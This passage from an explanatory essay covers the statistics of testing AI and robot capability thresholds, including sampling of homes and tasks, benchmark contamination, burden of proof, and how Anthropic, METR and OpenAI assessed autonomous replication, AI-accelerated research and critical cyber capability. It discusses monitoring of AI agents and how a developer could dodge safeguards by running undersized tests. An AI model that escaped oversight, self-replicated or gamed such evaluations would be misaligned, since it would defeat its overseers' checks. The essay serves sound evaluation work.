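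The better rule depends on how work combines abilities. If every job used only one of the ten domains, and jobs were spread evenly among them, the arithmetic mean would be the share of work the system could do. If every job used all ten, the weakest domain would set the limit, so the minimum would be a better guide. Most work falls between these cases, and good tools move it towards the first. Nobody has yet measured where it falls well enough to justify a particular value of p. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

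For dangerous abilities, a strict rule is the less cautious choice because it can give a dangerous model a low score. A model with no long-term memory and poor hearing might still be able to attack a power grid, yet its minimum score would be near zero, and even its arithmetic mean would combine its skill at hacking with its failures at music. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately from AGI because some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before a system does well in all ten domains.

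## Sampling and the decision that a threshold has been crossed

Nobody can try every chore in every home, so a tester must judge a robot from a sample. Testing for a threshold of 80% of tasks in 80% of settings requires two samples, one of homes and one of chores within each home. Statisticians call this *two-stage sampling*. If either sample is too small or badly chosen, a robot below the threshold can appear to pass.

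### More tasks in the same homes

Suppose a tester picks 10 homes at random and gives the robot 20 randomly chosen chores in each. These 200 attempts are weaker evidence about homes in general than 200 attempts in 200 different homes. If the robot's camera works badly in one dim flat, the robot will fail at many chores there for the same reason.

The *design effect* measures how much information the tester loses:

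design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of tasks per home and r is how alike results within a home are. If r is 0, two results from the same home are no more alike than two from different homes. If r is 1, every attempt in a home has the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate the pooled success rate equally well. The table assumes that r is 0.2.

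| Homes | Tasks per home | Attempts | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4.8 | 42 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Adding 800 attempts in the same ten homes provides only about as much information as adding six independent attempts. However many chores the tester adds, ten homes can never provide more information than 10/r, or 50, independent attempts.

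Language model tests with grouped questions have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) about three times as large, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28. The r for homes could be quite different, but 0.2 isn't an extreme assumption.

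Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, the robot moves from job to job without a reset, so a part it drops in one job could spoil the next. The paper advises testers to treat the whole run as the unit of evidence, or at least to account for the links between jobs.

The chores are also a sample, so if the tester uses the same 20 chores in every home, an unlucky choice affects the results in every home. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational and psychological testing, accounts for several such sources of variation together. Suppose differences between homes account for 20% of the variation in results, differences between chores for another 20%, and everything else for 60%. Testing the same 20 chores in ten homes then gives about as much precision as 30 independent attempts. Testing them in a hundred homes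 gives about as much as 81, and adding more homes can never raise this figure above 100. Drawing new chores for each home removes that limit, though it makes the homes harder to compare.

Repeating the same task helps even less. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repetition would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

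### Treating the test as the whole population

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake known as the *fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, retells Clark's thought experiment, in which two experimenters compare how people handle nouns and verbs. Each tests people on a random selection of nouns and verbs. One finds a significantly higher result for nouns, and the other, using different words, finds a significantly higher result for verbs. Both may be right about the words they tested, but neither has shown anything about nouns and verbs in general.

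Some language researchers have treated a sample of words as if it contained all the words they cared about. Testing more people on the same words makes the researchers more confident without correcting this mistake. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives could be at least ten times as common as intended. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reports that the same mistake was widespread in brain-imaging studies, so their conclusions technically applied only to the exact faces or words they had shown people.

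A robotics company makes this mistake if it runs 1,000 attempts at ten chores in three homes and reports a success rate of "85%, plus or minus 2 points". That margin may be right for those 30 combinations of chore and home, but it is far too narrow for a claim about household chores in unfamiliar homes.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test could have contained other questions. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better on that kind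 of work. Most capability thresholds are about generalized accuracy. A threshold for loading dishwashers, for example, is meant to cover dishwashers that were not in the test.

The publication also recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and separate differences between questions from inconsistency across attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two problem sets, one about data tables and one about logic. Language models averaged roughly 83% on both. They were more consistent on any single table question than on a single logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. A tester with money for more attempts should therefore prioritize new questions for the tables, while repeating questions would be more useful for the logic problems.

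A new version of an old task may not be equivalent to the original. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests in which people may use AI, points out that changing a surface detail can make a question easier or harder for an AI model even when it makes no difference to people. The paper recommends measuring the AI's performance on every version.

### How many homes have to pass

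Suppose for now that the tester can tell for certain whether the robot does at least 80% of the chores in a given home. If exactly 80% of all homes pass, the chance that n randomly chosen homes all pass is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 homes and 4.4% for 14. A tester who wants 95% confidence that at least 80% of homes pass therefore needs 14 random homes, all of which must pass.

Engineers use the same calculation for products. Quality Digest gives the formula as

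n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the required confidence and R is the required share of successes. With C at 95% and R at 80%, n is 13.4, which rounds up to 14. *reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021) works through the same case for a car's remote start button. Its answer is 13 or 14, depending on what the calculation assumes before any testing.

A test can allow one failure if the tester plans for it and visits more homes. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, shows how to calculate the number of trials needed. To show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one. (Collins's summary gives the two percentages the other way round.) For the 80% bar and 95% confidence, the method gives the following rules.

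| Homes tested | Homes that must pass | Chance of success for a robot that passes in 90% of all homes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 34% |
| 30 | 28 | 41% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

All four rules limit the risk of a false pass to about 5%, but the small tests do this by rejecting most robots that deserve to pass. The maker of a good robot would therefore benefit most from a larger test.

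These rules belong to the theory of *tolerance intervals*, which are ranges that contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) traces the approach to the statistician Walter Shewhart's work on quality control and credits Samuel Wilks with the theory. Wilks's method uses the measurements as the limits. Suppose a robot fails an 80/80 test because its lowest coverage in 14 random homes is 72%. Even without knowing how coverage varies between homes, the tester can still tell a buyer with 95% confidence that the robot does at least 72% of the chores in at least 80% of homes.

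Nuclear engineers apply a stricter version to computer simulations of reactor accidents, requiring 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that an analyst who repeats the procedure has a non-negligible chance of getting a higher limit. Household tests have a similar weakness, since a robot that passes in 90% of homes might pass in all 14 on its first test but would fail a repeat 77% of the time. The first result is still evidence that the robot's pass rate is above 80%, because a robot at or below that rate would be unlikely to achieve it, but it is poor evidence that the robot would pass the next test.

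### Homes judged on too few tasks

The tester also has to estimate whether each home passes. Suppose the robot tries ten chores, drawn at random from a long list, and the home passes if the robot completes at least eight. A home where the robot can really do 70% of the chores will pass 38% of the time. The table compares this with a test of 100 chores per home.

| True coverage in the home | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 | Chance of at least 80 out of 100 |
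|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 2% |
| 75% | 53% | 15% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 85% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% |

If the robot's true coverage is 75% in every home, no home meets the standard. But when each home is tested on ten chores, about 53% of homes appear to meet it. In a casual test of five homes, the robot would appear to pass in at least four of them 22% of the time.

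Errors can also make a good robot fail the test. If its true coverage is 85% in every home, every home meets the standard, but each has an 18% chance of appearing to fail. The robot would then pass the 14-home test only about 6% of the time. The 14-home rule accounts for an unlucky choice of homes, but not for errors in judging whether each home meets the standard.

Testing a joint threshold therefore takes many attempts. A tester estimating a pooled rate does best to visit many homes and try one or two chores in each. For a joint threshold, the tester must also judge each home reliably, which takes many chores per home. Fourteen homes with 100 chores each would mean 1,400 attempts. If the population is a short list of 20 chores, however, the tester can try all 20 and remove the error that comes from sampling chores.

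A less demanding option is to check how widely the scores vary. If true coverage is 75% in every home, scores out of ten will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 chores by chance alone. If the observed scores vary no more than that, the tester has little reason to think that true coverage is higher in a home with nine successes than in one with six. The average of 75% is then a better guide than the share of homes that reached eight.

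### Current guidance for robots and language models

Recent guidance on robots recommends many more trials than most demonstrations include. *RoboLab* (2026) runs each simulated task ten times, and warns that this leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and 19 points when it is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about single tasks, which reduces the margins to about 10 and 6 points.

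The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. A reliable comparison at those rates takes about 356 independent trials for each system, and more if the trials share a set-up or an operator. Even 38 successes in 50 trials (76%) support a lower bound of only about 64%. With only five tasks, as in a test in one of Anthropic's early safety policies, a single lucky result moves the score by 20 percentage points.

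Many researchers don't publish enough information for readers to calculate a margin of error. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Only 70 gave the number of trials, and 98 gave a success criterion, but no two used the same criterion.

Testers can save trials with a *sequential test*, which lets them check results as they go and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% from one such method. Stopping whenever the score looks good, without a statistical rule, raises the risk of a false pass. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to results more informative than pass or fail. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, but the real environments still have to be a random sample of the places that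 matter.

Miller advises publishing a standard error with every language model score, adjusting it for questions that come in related groups, and comparing two models question by question. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates much of this. According to *evalci*, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also offers voluntary advice, with public comments due by the end of March 2026. Most of these methods are decades old, so a company that publishes a percentage without a standard error in 2026 had suitable methods available.

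### Volunteers and chosen demonstrations

All these calculations assume random samples. A *convenience sample*, made up of whatever homes are easiest to reach, can be biased, and the margin of error doesn't include that bias. Suppose half of all homes are tidy, and a robot passes in 95% of tidy homes and 55% of cluttered ones, or 75% of homes overall. If tidy households are three times as likely to volunteer, the robot will pass in about 85% of the tested homes. Testing 10,000 volunteers would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 10 percentage points too high.

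McVittie and colleagues simulated a similar problem in medicine, where people who live longer with a disease are more likely to enter a study. When they used the standard formula to choose a sample size for 80% coverage at 95% confidence, the sample was almost always too small to provide that confidence. They could correct the formula when they knew how the bias worked. Similarly, someone testing robots in homes could give cluttered homes more weight after learning how rarely their residents volunteer, but reweighting can't help if those residents never volunteer.

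Demonstrations are harder to correct because the maker may choose the homes after seeing the results. A robot that works in half of all homes would work in about 14 of 28 random homes. Film of those 14 would look the same as film of a robot that succeeded in all of 14 random homes. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes a related risk in psychology, where a researcher's freedom to choose test items can contribute to false positives, even though there may be good reasons for each choice.

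A genuine demonstration proves that the robot succeeded at least once. That may be enough for an investor at an early stage, and it may be reason enough to investigate a dangerous capability. Estimating the share of homes in which the robot succeeds requires counting every attempt, preferably from a list that someone other than the maker drew up in advance.

### Training on the test

Even a good random sample becomes a less reliable test if developers keep using it. A robot that has practised in the 14 test homes may do well there and badly elsewhere. Repeated testing can also give a misleading result without any practice. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its robot, each of which would pass in only 80% of all homes, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that at least one version passes in all 14 test homes is 59%.

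The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and its solution must pass automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experienced engineers screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. It became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

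One reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or the original programmers' fixes. In one case, GPT-5.2 repeated an entire fix after seeing only a short piece of the problem description.

The other reason was that many problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 hadn't solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were hard for o3.

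These faults have opposite effects on an 80% threshold. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and scored 80% overall would have solved 400 of the other 418 problems, or 96%, so the faulty problems would make the threshold look further away than it was. Contamination makes it look closer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The top score had crossed 80%, but nobody could tell from it what share of ordinary software problems the model could solve.

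#### Fresh and hidden samples

OpenAI switched to the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Because those problems are also public, they may become more contaminated over time. Writing new problems privately, as OpenAI did for GDPval, or keeping them hidden would protect a test for longer. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

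Both remedies have drawbacks. Private tasks need experts to write them and often to grade them. Outsiders can't easily check a hidden test for errors, and screening can miss them. OpenAI's audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem, found many faults that earlier screening had missed. A hidden test can also leak, because a model on the developer's computers has to receive the questions to answer them. New samples avoid this problem but make scores harder to compare over time, unless testers run the old and new versions side by side.

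For household robots, a fresh sample means new homes, because the robot's cameras record each home it visits and the maker can train on the recordings. If a robot fails in 14 homes and the maker retests it in the same 14 six months later, the maker is no longer testing it in unfamiliar places.

### Declaring too early or too late

A tester can wrongly declare that a robot has crossed a threshold, or fail to declare it when the robot has. For a given sample, changing the decision rule to make one error less common makes the other more common.

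Vaccination campaigns have long made decisions of this kind. *Routine immunisation coverage*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, includes a measure of the percentage of districts in which at least 80% of children have had a third dose of a particular vaccine. This is a settings-first measure with districts in place of homes. To judge a single district quickly, health workers can use *lot quality assurance sampling*, which factories developed to decide whether to ship a batch of goods, according to *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*. The inspector sets a level that is clearly good enough, a level that is clearly too low, and a maximum risk of error at each. These four numbers determine the sample size and the number of failures allowed.

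In Niger, for example, researchers set the levels at 90% and 70% vaccinated. *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* reports that their rule was to check 30 people in each group and accept the group if no more than five were unvaccinated. A group at 70% had an 8% chance of wrongly passing, and a group at 90% had a 7% chance of wrongly failing.

Pezzoli, Conteh and colleagues (2012), in *Intervene before leaving*, used a similar rule during a vaccination campaign in Sierra Leone. They checked 50 people in each of 20 areas, in five clusters of ten, and rejected an area if more than seven were unvaccinated. Five areas failed for measles, so health workers could return to them before the campaign ended. If coverage had varied between clusters as much as the plan allowed for, the design effect would have been 2.68 in an area with 75% coverage and 5.66 in one with 90%. A sample of 50 would then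 have given only as much information as about 19 independently sampled people in the first area and 9 in the second.

The rule often gives the wrong answer in the grey area between the two levels. *Performance of small cluster surveys and the clustered LQAS design* tested such rules on data from Mali. The rules flagged every area below the lower level for extra vaccination, along with many areas between the levels and a few above the upper one that didn't need it. Erring in this direction is sensible when a second visit costs much less than an outbreak.

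The *burden of proof* determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a threshold is 80% of settings, and a tester assesses 14 random ones correctly.

| Settings that pass | Conclusion with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | the system passes in at least 80% of all settings |
| 9 to 13 | none |
| 8 or fewer | the system passes in fewer than 80% of all settings |

A robot maker who has to prove that its robot has reached the 80% threshold needs it to pass in all 14 sampled homes. The robot has an even chance of doing this only if it passes in about 95% of all homes, which makes 95% the effective threshold. If the settings are company networks and an AI developer has to prove that its model hasn't reached 80%, the model counts as having reached it when it passes on nine or more of the 14 sampled networks. The effective threshold is then only about 60%. With 100 settings instead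 of 14, the effective thresholds are about 86% and 72%, so a larger test reduces the effect of the burden of proof without removing it.

For a milestone, it makes sense for the company to bear the burden of proof, since a few months' delay does little harm. For a dangerous capability, the case for making the developer prove safety is strong if triggering the threshold too early leads to some extra security, while triggering it too late could allow a successful attack on a power grid. The case is weaker if the trigger would stop a useful product for a year.

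The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. If safeguards apply only after someone proves that a model has crossed the 80% threshold, a developer can avoid them by testing on only 13 networks, because even 13 successes would fall short of 95% confidence. A developer with a borderline model has a reason to pay for a larger test if safeguards apply until the developer proves that the model is below the threshold.

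## Percentage triggers in AI developers' safety policies

From September 2023 to October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to tighten its safeguards or pause training if a model scored 50% on a set of tasks. It then replaced this trigger with descriptions of whole jobs and, later, of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe their most serious levels in words. Several of these descriptions still depend on shares of tasks and settings, but they use "fully", "all" and "many" instead of numbers.

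### Half of five tasks

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described a level of danger called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training a model at that level. A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of *autonomous replication*, the ability to gather resources, copy itself and keep running without human help.

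To test for this, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model would get ten tries at each task and pass if at least one succeeded. Anthropic chose this lenient rule because a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often. A model would meet the trigger if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks as examples and expected to change them substantially.

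With five tasks, "at least half" means three. A model could meet the trigger with three successes in 50 tries (6%), if each came on a different task. A model that always succeeded at two tasks and never at the others would have 20 successes in 50 tries (40%) and still miss it. The rule measures how many kinds of task a model can do at all, which is reasonable for an early sign of danger.

In the main text of the policy, however, Anthropic described the bar as a "50% aggregate success rate". Readers could easily mistake this for a pooled rate over all tries, which would require 25 successes in 50. Anthropic explained only in the appendix that it meant the share of tasks passed.

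The appendix also specifies testing details that a percentage alone leaves out. Testers could spend about $1,000 on each try, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, so a full round could cost $50,000. They were to use the best elicitation techniques they knew, train the model on similar tasks and replace any task it had memorised. A person would read the records of its attempts to check that failures weren't due to a poor set-up.

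Anthropic promised to pause training and analyse the risk if a model met the trigger before the stronger security was ready. If it found after pausing that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. The policy therefore relied partly on judgement from the start.

### The dispute over what the 50% meant

The policy was unclear about whether the 50% applied to the five listed tasks or to the wider population of similar tasks. It was also unclear whether a model that reached 50% was already at the dangerous level or only approaching it.

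In the main text, Anthropic wrote that the score on the listed tasks "defined" early signs of autonomous replication. In the appendix, it called the tests warning signs and said it chose a conservative 50% to leave a safety buffer, which it aimed to make sixfold in *effective compute*. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed the trigger in one test should still have been below the dangerous level at the next.

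In May 2024, Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 Opus model called a score of 50% on five tasks a "yellow line". An outside critic objected that Anthropic's policy had made this score the threshold, so the company couldn't reduce it to a warning without formally amending the policy. The model hadn't reached 50%, so the critic didn't accuse Anthropic of ignoring a crossed threshold. An Anthropic employee replied that the disagreement was about terminology, explaining that the "yellow line" was the score at which the company could no longer rule out the dangerous level and would act.

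Another participant read the threshold as 50% of *all* tasks of the kind described, and the five tasks as a sample of them. In October 2024 the critic withdrew the objection, accepting that the policy was ambiguous and hadn't clearly made the commitment.

In the October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that it replaced the placeholder tasks, although one reading of the policy would have required it to amend the policy as well. It did so because it believed the new tests were a better measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This explanation favours the wider reading, since replacing the sample makes sense only if the bar applies to the whole population of such tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses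 posed minimal risk.

If the five tasks were a sample, they were a very small one. Suppose a model can pass 60% of all such tasks, under the one-in-ten rule, and a tester draws five at random. The chance that it passes two or fewer is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 32%.

The test would therefore miss this model about one time in three, even though it is above the 50% bar. The next table shows how the chance of setting off the trigger depends on the model's ability, the mark and the number of tasks.

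| Share of all such tasks the model can pass | At least 3 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 47% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 66% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 81% | 59% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% | 87% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% | 98% |

On the wider reading, three out of five is a poor early warning, because a model can pass the threshold across the whole population of tasks and still fall short on the listed ones. Lowering the mark to two out of five would cut the risk of missing the 60% model to 9%, but it would raise a false alarm for nearly half of models that can do 30% of the tasks. An easier list would also help. If the listed tasks were easy enough that the 60% model could pass 80% of tasks like them, it would miss the three-out-of-five mark only 6% of the time.

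### From tasks to whole jobs

Anthropic dropped the trigger in October 2024. The old score became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

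A new threshold for AI research became the main test of autonomy, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the largest change, in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced two thresholds with one.

| Date | Version | What a model or the company must reach |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | one success in ten tries on at least half of the tasks |
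| October 2024 | 2.0 | full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, or a dramatic acceleration in effective compute |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | the same two abilities, as separate levels |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in one year |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | the same, with "progress" clarified to mean overall AI capabilities |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | replacement of all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress |

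Version 3.4 was still the latest in early November 2026. Its test for whether models could replace the research staff is a coverage threshold of 100%, because "fully" substituting for the staff means doing every task in their jobs. The models' cost counts as "competitive" if it is no more than five times that of the people.

A 100% threshold avoids arguments about how to weight the tasks, but a single task beyond the models' abilities can prevent it from being crossed. Suppose models can do every research task except one that takes up 10% of the staff's time. The models can't fully replace the staff, but if the staff hand over everything else and spend all their time on that task, the department could do up to ten times as much work.

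The doubling test is meant for cases like this. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling.

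Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might have a much smaller effect, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Version 3.0 could be read as meaning either kind of doubling, so Anthropic clarified it in April.

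The July revision dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but help from AI keeps it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without that help, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend gives no strong reason to expect an acceleration. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

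### A survey in place of a test

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. Its models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

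METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would hardly show that the risk was very low.

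Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

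METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It warned that people may be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording could also have influenced staff, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

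METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Evidence from public use can help a later review, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model.

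METR also questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously. The doubling test in Anthropic's later policy covers this possibility, but it requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving and why.

### The finding that progress had doubled

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the updated threshold. According to Webull, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. It concluded that its models didn't meet the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

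METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day. Anthropic had given METR extensive access to internal data, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

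This estimate is centred on the threshold, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The company was well short if the true figure was 1.3 and far past if it was 3. The verdict depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the METR assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

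On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the announcement was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier assessment was about a single model.

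The difference could still matter because Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't make clear whether a finding based on future models would trigger this requirement.

Crossing the threshold no longer implies a pause. For this level, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development work, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends stronger protections for the whole industry but can't commit to following them alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed the policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could force very costly safeguards or a pause. The November announcement fits this reasoning. A company can more readily admit that it has crossed a threshold when the admission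 has fewer consequences, but the threshold then provides less protection.

### OpenAI's Critical level and the meaning of "many"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

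The part about unknown flaws resembles a joint coverage threshold. Severity levels replace tasks, and the required share is "all". Critical systems are the settings, with "many" in place of a percentage. The order is unclear here too. Suppose a model can exploit only minor flaws in four systems, only moderate flaws in four others and only severe flaws in another four. If "many" means four, the model can exploit flaws of each severity in many systems, but it can't exploit all three in any single system.

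"Many" can also refer to a number instead of a share. A model that could break into 2% of 10,000 critical systems could break into 200, which most people would call many, although 2% is far below a 10% threshold. A number is arguably a better basis for a safeguard, because the harm depends on how many systems an attacker breaks into, regardless of how many others stay secure. It also doesn't require a full list of the world's critical systems.

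OpenAI does use numbers when applying its framework. Before running its automated tests, it sets *indicative thresholds*, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal group of leaders then weighs the scores with other evidence to make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company's leadership makes the final decision.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and the views of experts.

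OpenAI acted because it could not rule the level out, which is a weaker finding than showing that Astra had reached it. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the level. OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The 2025 framework calls for halting development of a model that reaches Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The pause OpenAI announced in August was partial, and it continued developing Astra under stricter controls.

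#### Evidence from one network

Suppose a tester builds and secures a simulated company network without planting any weakness, and a model takes it over without help in every run.

This would be good evidence about the "hardened" and "without human intervention" conditions but much weaker evidence about "many", because all the runs used the same network. If the tester had chosen that network at random from all hardened networks, success there would show with 95% confidence only that the model could break into at least 5% of them. More runs on the same network wouldn't raise this figure.

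But the tester might have made the network harder than most real ones, and a model that succeeds on a very hard target will often succeed on easier ones. If so, and if networks differed mainly in difficulty, a single success could be strong evidence about many networks.

This argument is weakest in its comparison with real networks. A simulated network may have no active defenders, or may give the model more initial access than a real attacker would have. Tests on several networks built by different teams, including some with active defenders, would be much better evidence about "many".

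### Magic and Google DeepMind

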